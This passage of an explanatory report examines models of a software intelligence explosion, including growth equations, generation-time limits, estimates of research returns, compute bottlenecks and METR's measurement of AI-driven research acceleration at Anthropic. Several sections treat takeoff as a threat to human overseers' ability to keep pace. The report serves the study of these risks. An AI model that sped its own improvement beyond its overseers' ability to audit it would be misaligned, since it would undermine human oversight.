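| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
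| 5 | 14 | 32 | about 370 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | about 44 million |
| 10 | 77 | 1,024 | no value |

In the last column, the first doubling takes a little over eleven months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so the formula diverges at about 7.2 years. In the first column, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. *A* keeps growing, but after ten years it is only 77 times its starting value, compared with 1,024 times under exponential growth.

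After one year the three columns are almost the same, so someone who could measure *A* only to within 10% would not know which future to expect. Current measures of AI ability are less precise than that. Ord warns that behaviour near the border is extremely sensitive to small differences, while the measurements are rough and noisy. Reality may well lie near the border, since Tadepalli's central estimate of the ratio for efficiency gains is 1.07.

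Few people who use these models expect *A* to reach infinity, and some economists have even argued that a sound model of knowledge should not allow it. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) objects that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time. Such a model can describe a period of acceleration well and still be wrong about how it ends. The equations of gravity also produce infinities, which physicists take as marking where the theory stops applying. Several researchers found that world population had followed a curve heading for infinity on a definite date, but it stopped following that curve in about 1970.

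Making dA/dt proportional to a power of *A* is also an assumption. Ord considers a loop in which dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A). This could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the others' findings spread. Growth would then be faster than any exponential but would never reach a singularity. Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

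### What the simple model leaves out

The step L = CA treats labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He replaces the single quantity with *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

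In his model, an explosion happens only if capability and efficiency both rise fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, and progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of computing power is spread over more and more tasks. Capability and efficiency each have their own version of the ratio *r*, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates. AI never takes over every task in this model, but an explosion can still happen if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough.

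In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Solomonoff (1985) modelled machines as additional computer scientists, much as recent authors do, but he worried that this might underestimate them. He wrote in an afterthought that a machine with *n* times the capacity should be worth much more than *n* separate scientists, because its parts can share everything they know, while people have to put their ideas into words. Ord calls the standard model a "labour explosion" and similarly regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

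Ord's lower bound and Tadepalli's objection mostly apply at different times. The standard model begins when AI can do research as well as people, so extra intelligence could only add to the result. Tadepalli's objection matters most before that point, when many copies of a limited model still cannot do some of the necessary work. We are now in that earlier period, which the simple equation describes poorly.

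The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes it by making research output depend on labour raised to the power α and experimental computing power raised to the power 1 − α. If the supply of chips is fixed, the growth exponent falls to 1 + λα − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, as in the last column of the table, an α of 0.5 would lower the exponent from 1.2 to 0.9. A shortage of chips for experiments could therefore turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one.

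### Improvement comes in rounds

In all these equations, *A* rises continuously and every small gain immediately helps produce the next. Real improvements arrive in rounds, because a company must finish training a model before that model can help with the next one. Ord's August 2026 analysis shows that improving in rounds changes the conditions under which a singularity is possible.

He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. If the microphone and speaker are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People hear a smooth howl because these steps are so short, but the steps in AI development can last months.

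If every round takes at least some minimum time, however short, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, no matter how large, so *A* must still be finite on that date. For example, an exponent of 2 gives a singularity in the continuous model, but with rounds of a fixed length, *A* grows much faster than exponentially and never becomes infinite.

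For a singularity, the *generation time*, the time needed to go once around the loop, has to shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. Ord calls the requirement for a finite total the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about crossing infinitely many distances. The gains must also add up without limit, but they can get smaller every time. Ord proves that both conditions are necessary for a singularity and that together they are sufficient.

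Two of his examples show that a process without a singularity can, at first, grow much faster than one with a singularity. In the first, the *n*th round takes 1/n of a year, and each round multiplies *A* by 2^A. There is no singularity, because the rounds don't shrink quite fast enough. But if *A* starts at 1, it goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, a little over two years in, it has 620 digits. In the second example, the rounds shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the *n*th round adds only 1/n to *A*. This does lead to a singularity, but *A* takes about a century to become infinite. After two years, it has risen only from 1 to about 3.

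Overseers would have far more to fear from the first process. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on its behaviour in the limit, and a takeoff could get out of control long before the limit matters. Ord argues that even if AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

Generation time is also different from doubling time. A loop that doubles *A* every second and a loop that quadruples it every two seconds have the same doubling time but different generation times. If a company releases one model every six months and each improves on the last by a larger factor, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at six months. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of work on recursive self-improvement, similarly notes that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten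 the next.

### Solomonoff's series with a floor

Solomonoff's model depends on each round of improvement being shorter than the last. In 1985, computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years. He assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that people would use the cheaper computers to run artificial computer scientists. Once there were as many of these as human ones, the doubling time would fall from four years to two.

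Solomonoff's full equations also include how much people spend. If people spend enough each year to buy, at starting prices, the equivalent of the whole human community of computer scientists, the equations go to infinity after about four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21, which is less than five times as long as at full spending. He wrote that an infinite result usually means the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought a hundredfold growth of the scientific community within those 11 years very likely.

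Ord uses a simplified version in which AI does all the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the rest take 1 year, half a year, a quarter and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

In the model, the amount of AI labour becomes infinite after four years. This singularity remains even if improvement happens in discrete rounds, because the rounds satisfy the Zeno condition (infinitely many of them fit into a finite time).

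A minimum generation time removes the singularity. Suppose each round takes at least a month, because people or machines have to build something, run it and check the result. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before, and finish about six weeks before the end of the fourth year. Infinitely many more doublings would fit into those six weeks if there were no minimum. Instead, the sixth doubling takes a month rather than about three weeks, and so does every later one. Growth is then exponential, at 12 doublings a year, which multiplies computer speed by 4,096 annually.

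This would still leave auditors with little time. At the start, they had two years to study each generation. If they need three weeks to test a system and agree on a response, as in the earlier example, they would now have little more than a week left to act. This would count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition, but not under Cunningham and colleagues', which requires a true singularity.

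The closest modern equivalent of Solomonoff's rounds is the time needed to train a new model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates very roughly that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.2. Retraining raises the number to six, because developers must use one doubling to halve training time instead of to improve the model. In the paper's worked example, this would delay the singularity from 7.2 years to about 8.7.

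The delay is small only if developers gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. If full automation arrived suddenly, while a run still took 100 days, retraining would matter more. In one simulation, retraining lengthened the time to the singularity from 5 months to 16. The analysis also assumes that developers can always shorten training by spreading it over more chips. Ord expects this to stop working at some point, leaving a minimum training time.

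### Phases and ceilings

Ord thinks a floor on generation time is particularly likely, because useful scaffold edits would soon run out, and training runs and factories always take some time. Once generation time reaches that floor, growth becomes linear if each round adds a fixed amount to *A*, and exponential if each round multiplies *A* by a fixed factor.

In the second case, which Ord finds quite plausible, an explosion starts with the exponential growth that human researchers produce alone. As AI takes over more of the work, generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so progress becomes faster than exponential. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth continues at a steady but very high rate. Finally, *A* levels off as it approaches some upper limit.

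The growth rate stops rising when AI research is fully automated and generation time has reached its floor. An overseer could easily misread this leveling off on a chart of growth rates, because the end of the acceleration would also be the start of the fastest period.

Several limits could stop an intelligence explosion. Neural networks may never be as good as the best system that could run on the same chips. Training data contain little information about some subjects, and even a very intelligent system cannot recover what they leave out. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and it could not predict every chaotic system. Improvement might also stop much earlier, because of some limitation in the AI that began it. Ord concludes that it is a mistake to assume that every intelligence explosion ends close to perfect rationality. Different explosions might end at quite different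 levels.

A ceiling can slow progress long before *A* reaches it. In Forethought's model of the size of an explosion, the ratio *r* falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.5 and the ceiling is 30 doublings away (about a billionfold improvement), *r* falls to 1 after ten doublings. Progress then stops accelerating, when software is about a thousand times better than at the start and a further millionfold improvement is still possible. Forethought puts the real distance between a millionfold and ten-thousand-trillionfold, and admits that much of the estimate is guesswork. The steady fall in *r* is also an assumption, as *r* could stay high until just before the ceiling.

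### What *A* measures

Testing any of these models requires a number for *A*, and nobody agrees on what that number should be. Many authors use efficiency, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, because they can at least define it. Efficiency is not the same as intelligence. A system with unlimited computing power might still do badly at work with no clear way to score the answers, since much recent progress has come from training on problems where a program can check the result.

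People who agree on which of two systems is better can still measure progress on different scales. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant pace in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a given opponent. A claim that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down may therefore only reflect the choice of scale.

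Ord finds that singularities are less affected by this. If a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm, and if two measures can only become infinite together, either both have a singularity or neither does. Two measures can differ, however, when one can become infinite while the other stays finite. Suppose one engineer records the average time between a system's mistakes, while another records the percentage of tasks it gets right. When the system stops making mistakes, the first number becomes infinite and the second becomes 100%. An infinite value is possible here, even if the system can't do anything outside the test.

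One of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the *time horizon* estimated by the evaluation organisation METR, has this weakness. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

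A takeoff can also look sudden without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a case in which machine ability starts very low and rises in a straight line, with a growth exponent of zero. People are poor at distinguishing degrees of less-than-human ability, so they would see little change for a long time. The machine would then pass through the fairly narrow range of human ability and surprise everyone.

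A growth rate can keep rising without leading to a singularity. Suppose some measure *A* grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. The standard model would suggest a singularity, but Ord shows that if the rate kept rising in this way, *A* would follow e^(0.05t²), with *t* in months, which is finite at every date. *A* would still be more than a thousand times its starting value within a year. Measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence of an explosion, and suggests also tracking how quickly generation time is falling and how much further it could fall.

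Finally, the *A* that drives the loop may not be the ability that matters outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as making training code more efficient, from "broad" ones that are useful across the economy. AI's narrow capabilities might improve rapidly while its broad ones changed little. A company's internal measures could then rise explosively while its products improved at the usual pace. The loop itself would stall if the narrow capabilities left out some necessary part of AI research.

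## What past research data say about diminishing returns and bottlenecks

AI has not yet done all of AI research, so economists estimate the returns to research effort, *r*, from research done by people. They compare the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency over the same period. If total research effort doubled every two years and efficiency doubled every year, each doubling of effort produced two doublings of efficiency, and *r* would be 2. Applying such an estimate to an automated laboratory assumes that good ideas will get harder to find at the same rate for AI systems as they did for people.

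Efficiency is easier to measure than research effort, which has no natural unit. Researchers count authors, papers, staff or money, and the answer depends heavily on which they choose.

### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects several such comparisons. The best-documented one is for image recognition. The research group Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using the number of researchers in the field to measure effort, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of 1.4 for *r*, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

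Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what the image-recognition data leave out. They thought better scaffolds and fine-tuning might double *r*, and entirely new abilities might double it again, which gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. But computing power grew throughout the period, and in a software intelligence explosion it would stay fixed, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they are large enough to change whether *r* is above or below 1.

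Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added an estimate for language models. They counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language processing. They had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they used Bayesian statistics, starting from a wide range of possible values and giving more weight to those that fit the data. Their central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would slow down.

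Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that papers are a poor measure of research effort. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by computer vision research, which a count of language papers misses. Such omissions distort *r* if the missing effort grew faster or slower than the effort they counted.

They therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing power rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of OpenAI's research budget. Total research input then grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which puts *r* at about 0.96. Estimates of *r* for the same technology are therefore 1.9 when based on counts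 of papers and just under 1 when based on a company's resources.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use the paper-based estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate. They average the results for the three fields, which gives a λ (the payoff from adding researchers) of 1.40 and a β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find) of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

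The calculation begins when AI already does all the research. It assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research labour, that *r* stays the same while software improves several hundredfold, and that neither computing power nor data runs short.

The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. Forethought guesses that such a workforce might cut the doubling time to a month or two almost immediately.

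The value of λ is a more serious problem. It should be at most 1, but the estimate is 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable. But the timing also depends on λ itself. With the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about three years if λ is 0.6. The year and a half is therefore one possibility among several, even if the estimate of *r* is right.

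### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other preparatory work, and the rest to the final training of models it released.

A shortage of chips would hold back a much larger AI workforce less if labour and computing power are *substitutes* than if they are *complements*. Inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other. For example, a researcher who spots a flawed design by thinking about it saves the computing power needed to test it. Inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other. Drivers and lorries are complements, so a hundred drivers with one lorry can deliver hardly more than one driver can.

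Suppose a laboratory spends equal amounts on labour and experiments, and AI then multiplies its labour while its chips stay the same. The table shows how many times faster its research would go.

| How labour and computing power combine | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | about 50 | no limit |
| Borderline case | 10 | no limit |
| Mild complements | 6 | about 30 |
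| Perfect complements | 1 | 1 |

The limit of about 30 times today's pace for mild complements comes from *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, which applies it to an unlimited supply of "superintelligent God-like AIs". Research could not keep accelerating forever under such a limit, but at that pace a decade of progress would take four months, which is fast enough to overwhelm overseers.

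For the borderline case, Ho and Whitfill assume that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input and stays fixed. Only the remaining third then grows with AI labour, so they divide their estimates of *r* by three, which lowers even the highest from 1.9 to about 0.6.

This correction may be too large, because more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. In Forethought's example, if researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments on that scale. Better software would then add to both labour and experiments, so there would be no reason to divide by three.

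That reply fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose a test is informative only when it uses at least a hundredth of the computing power of a full training run. If a company has a fixed number of chips and always trains its main model on most of them, it can run the same number of informative tests no matter how efficient its software becomes.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily the companies could swap labour for computing power, or the reverse, as their relative price changed. Labour and computing power were substitutes when the estimate ignored the size of the largest models, but very strong complements when it assumed that useful experiments must keep up with the largest models. The data cannot test that assumption,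 so they do not settle whether limited computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion.

There is some evidence for each assumption. OpenAI accurately predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. But some of the most valuable discoveries, such as the Transformer, bring big gains when computing power is plentiful and fairly small ones when it is not. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, some apparent software progress depended on the supply of chips, and the historical estimates of *r* are too high for a world where that supply is fixed.

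Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation. Companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year and had little reason to look for anything else. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would look for different methods, and might find them. This is plausible, but we can't tell much from past data about how good those methods would be.

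### Data, difficult tasks and training time

Language models have learned mostly from internet text, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly worked around this in mathematics and programming, where a program can check a model's own attempts. AI research is also fairly well suited to this approach, since an agent can change training code and measure the result. Biology is less suited to it because getting answers requires slow and expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data might therefore limit what AI can do in other fields without stopping it from improving itself.

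Better data, rather than better algorithms, may have produced most past software progress. Some of those gains, such as the gains from filtering junk out of the training text, are available only once. Others may be repeatable, because AI systems can write practice problems and help build the simulated environments in which models learn by trial and error. Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely if data turned out to be the main source of progress, but they would not rule it out.

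Tasks that AI cannot do could also slow recursive self-improvement. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage becomes free, the whole run still costs half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason, with progress speeding up while AI works on the part it is good at, then stalling until it can improve the rest.

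METR saw something similar on a small scale when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. The agents' result comes from a single run, and later agents may make more progress before levelling off.

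Chan and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which an explosion can happen despite such tasks if the automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. They acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will matter. Historical estimates of *r* don't help, because they cover years when people did every task.

Past data also provide little evidence about how short training runs could become, which affects how soon progress would reach the minimum generation time that Ord expects. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train models faster, or keep improving one model through post-training instead of training a new one. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how far developers can take either approach.

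### A test for the present loop

Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach. They ask whether the partly automated loop that exists today is already strong enough to keep speeding itself up. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress gets faster with no increase in human labour, chips or any other outside input. In the version of their model that they compare with data, it happens if

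(return to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from efficiency) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another. The term for the return to research is 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures how good an AI is by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. Judging by past models, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If each point raised research effort by about 15%, a doubling of efficiency would roughly double research effort, and the next doubling would come as quickly as the last. For progress to accelerate, each point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

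When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably an overestimate. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

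The 15% threshold is uncertain. Their survey of existing estimates includes one in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still grew only threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. But inputs may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

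The 15% test also leaves out money. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data to build even better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model but do not yet have the numbers to test it. They expect it to run more slowly than the software loop, but it could still relieve a shortage of computing power that would otherwise stop an explosion.

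### Naam's objection

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the loop is much further from the threshold and estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, that the current pace already takes exponentially growing resources, and that researchers may need better AI just to maintain that pace. He still expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology, and says he could be wrong.

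Naam's figure looks severe compared with a gain of 9% when 15% is needed, but the model of Cunningham and colleagues can produce it. Labour is only one input to research, so a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity yields less than four times as much research. The model also offers a way to estimate the gain per point without staff surveys. It uses older work by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, which implies that making an AI model one point better is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. The gain in total research effort is that figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. No company publishes this share. If it were 10%, each point would add 1.5% to 3%, a tenth to a fifth of the 15% needed.

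The best reply to Naam is that this share is rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over past models understates what the next one will add. If running AI researchers took up all research spending, each point would add 15% to 30%, and the loop would reach or pass the threshold. Naam's figure would then describe an early stage of automation and would be a poor guide to later stages.

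But even a fully automated company would have to pay for experiments. If they still took two-thirds of its research spending, at most a third could go to running AI researchers, and each point would add only 5% to 10%. The reply to Naam therefore works only if AI researchers need relatively fewer experiments, or if a better model is worth many more copies than the older estimate suggests. The second is plausible because the estimate dates from 2023 and, as Tadepalli argued, many weak researchers may not match one strong one.

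Even if Naam is right, overseers might have little time. Forethought considers a case in which *r* is 0.7 and software efficiency doubles in the first month after AI becomes able to do all AI research. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so progress slows from the start, but efficiency still improves about thirtyfold in ten months.

### Beyond the range of the data

Jones's growth equation describes whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, research labour would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation might fit every past observation and still fail under those conditions. For example, it puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, which implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object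 that researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come before others.

More data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because labour and computing power have both grown quickly throughout the history of modern AI. Nobody has observed what happens when one grows rapidly while the other stays fixed. The growth in labour also came from hiring more people of roughly the same ability, whereas a better model is more like a cleverer researcher than an additional one. Staff counts can't be used to estimate how much that greater ability would contribute.

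Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. One would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much software progress they make. If those with less did nearly as well as those with more, computing power would be less of a bottleneck than many economists fear. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Others would change the algorithm and the training data separately to find out how much past progress came from data. Ho and Whitfill warn that a convincing test at the largest scale would cost as much as a leading company's main training run, so very few organisations could carry it out.

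*An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic, arguing that experiments in the next year or two would use AI that cannot yet do all of AI research. Such an AI will run out of improvements it can find, but that would not show that a more capable successor would too. This is a good reason not to conclude too much from the NanoGPT result. It is a weaker objection to randomised budgets and scaling tests. These measure how heavily research depends on computing power, and they can use human researchers.

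As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would be guesses, but they would come from people who choose between researchers and computing power whenever they set a budget.

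## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI now does some of the research at a few AI companies, and in the second half of 2026 some of their internal data became public. People draw three conclusions from these data: that AI speeds up AI research, that the speed-up compounds, and that progress is outrunning the people who oversee it. Either of the first two could be true without the next. AI might double a company's pace once, with no compounding. Overseers might fall behind even that steady pace, or keep up with a rising one if AI sped up their work as well.

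### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

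METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The real uncertainty is wider than the interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Its estimates then ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

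When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes any later rise look steeper.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no lasting change of pace. The scores of newer internal models, which the public has never used, make that explanation hard to believe. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the points well.

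Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. The team said it would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. The public figures alone give reason to estimate somewhat below two, because the fit to all developers gives a lower figure and the result depends so much on the choice of method.

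METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

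### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up their AI research. This worry is reasonable, but it makes the public less likely to see the strongest evidence for acceleration.

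The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but not the reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI or what METR learned about bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a finding that bears directly on whether a takeoff is possible. METR says that readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

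There are reasons to trust that judgement. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and openly criticised the redactions. It disclosed that it might lose access in future because of such criticism. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The wording of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report matters because the company's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling of research speed. In the public version, covered by Benzinga (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading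 indicators, which is too close to 2 for the difference to matter as a measurement.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers far more, perhaps tenfold. She means it would be as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day. This is a stronger claim than saying each researcher has become a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

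Cotra's calculation attributes better models to better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each has been supplying one doubling of effective computing power a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four while training compute still supplies one, algorithms must supply three, so algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms had been supplying two-thirds of the total, their progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because of uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

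This step is sound as long as training compute has not grown faster, and METR is confident that it has not. The lower part of the range seems more likely, because the less computing power contributes, the closer the factor is to two. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities.

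Next, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. If only labour speeds up, algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of that amount, so making it two to three times as fast requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. The table applies these two steps to several of METR's figures. Its ranges come from assuming that algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress.

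| Overall pace compared with before | Algorithmic progress needed | Researcher speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the first number. The choice of benchmark model can easily obscure the difference between 1.4 and 2, but 1.4 corresponds to researchers working three times as fast, and 2 to researchers working six to nine times as fast.

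The equal weighting is also a guess. If experiments counted for two-thirds of research, as in one estimate from OpenAI's budget, Cotra's four- to ninefold would become eight- to 27-fold. The figure could also be too high, because Anthropic may have given its faster researchers more chips. If computing power for experiments rose in step with labour, both would need to rise only two- to threefold. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to provide more chips, and calculates that the extra chips would bring AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

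Tadepalli is writing about the chips used to test ideas, so METR's confidence about training compute does not answer that argument. A loop that needs more chips in every round is not a software intelligence explosion, and a limit on chips would slow it down. This holds even if AI is still the underlying cause, in that without AI, the company would have had less reason to buy the chips it used for testing.

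In the last step, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers have to keep getting faster just to hold the new pace. This brings her estimate to about ten, which she calls very uncertain.

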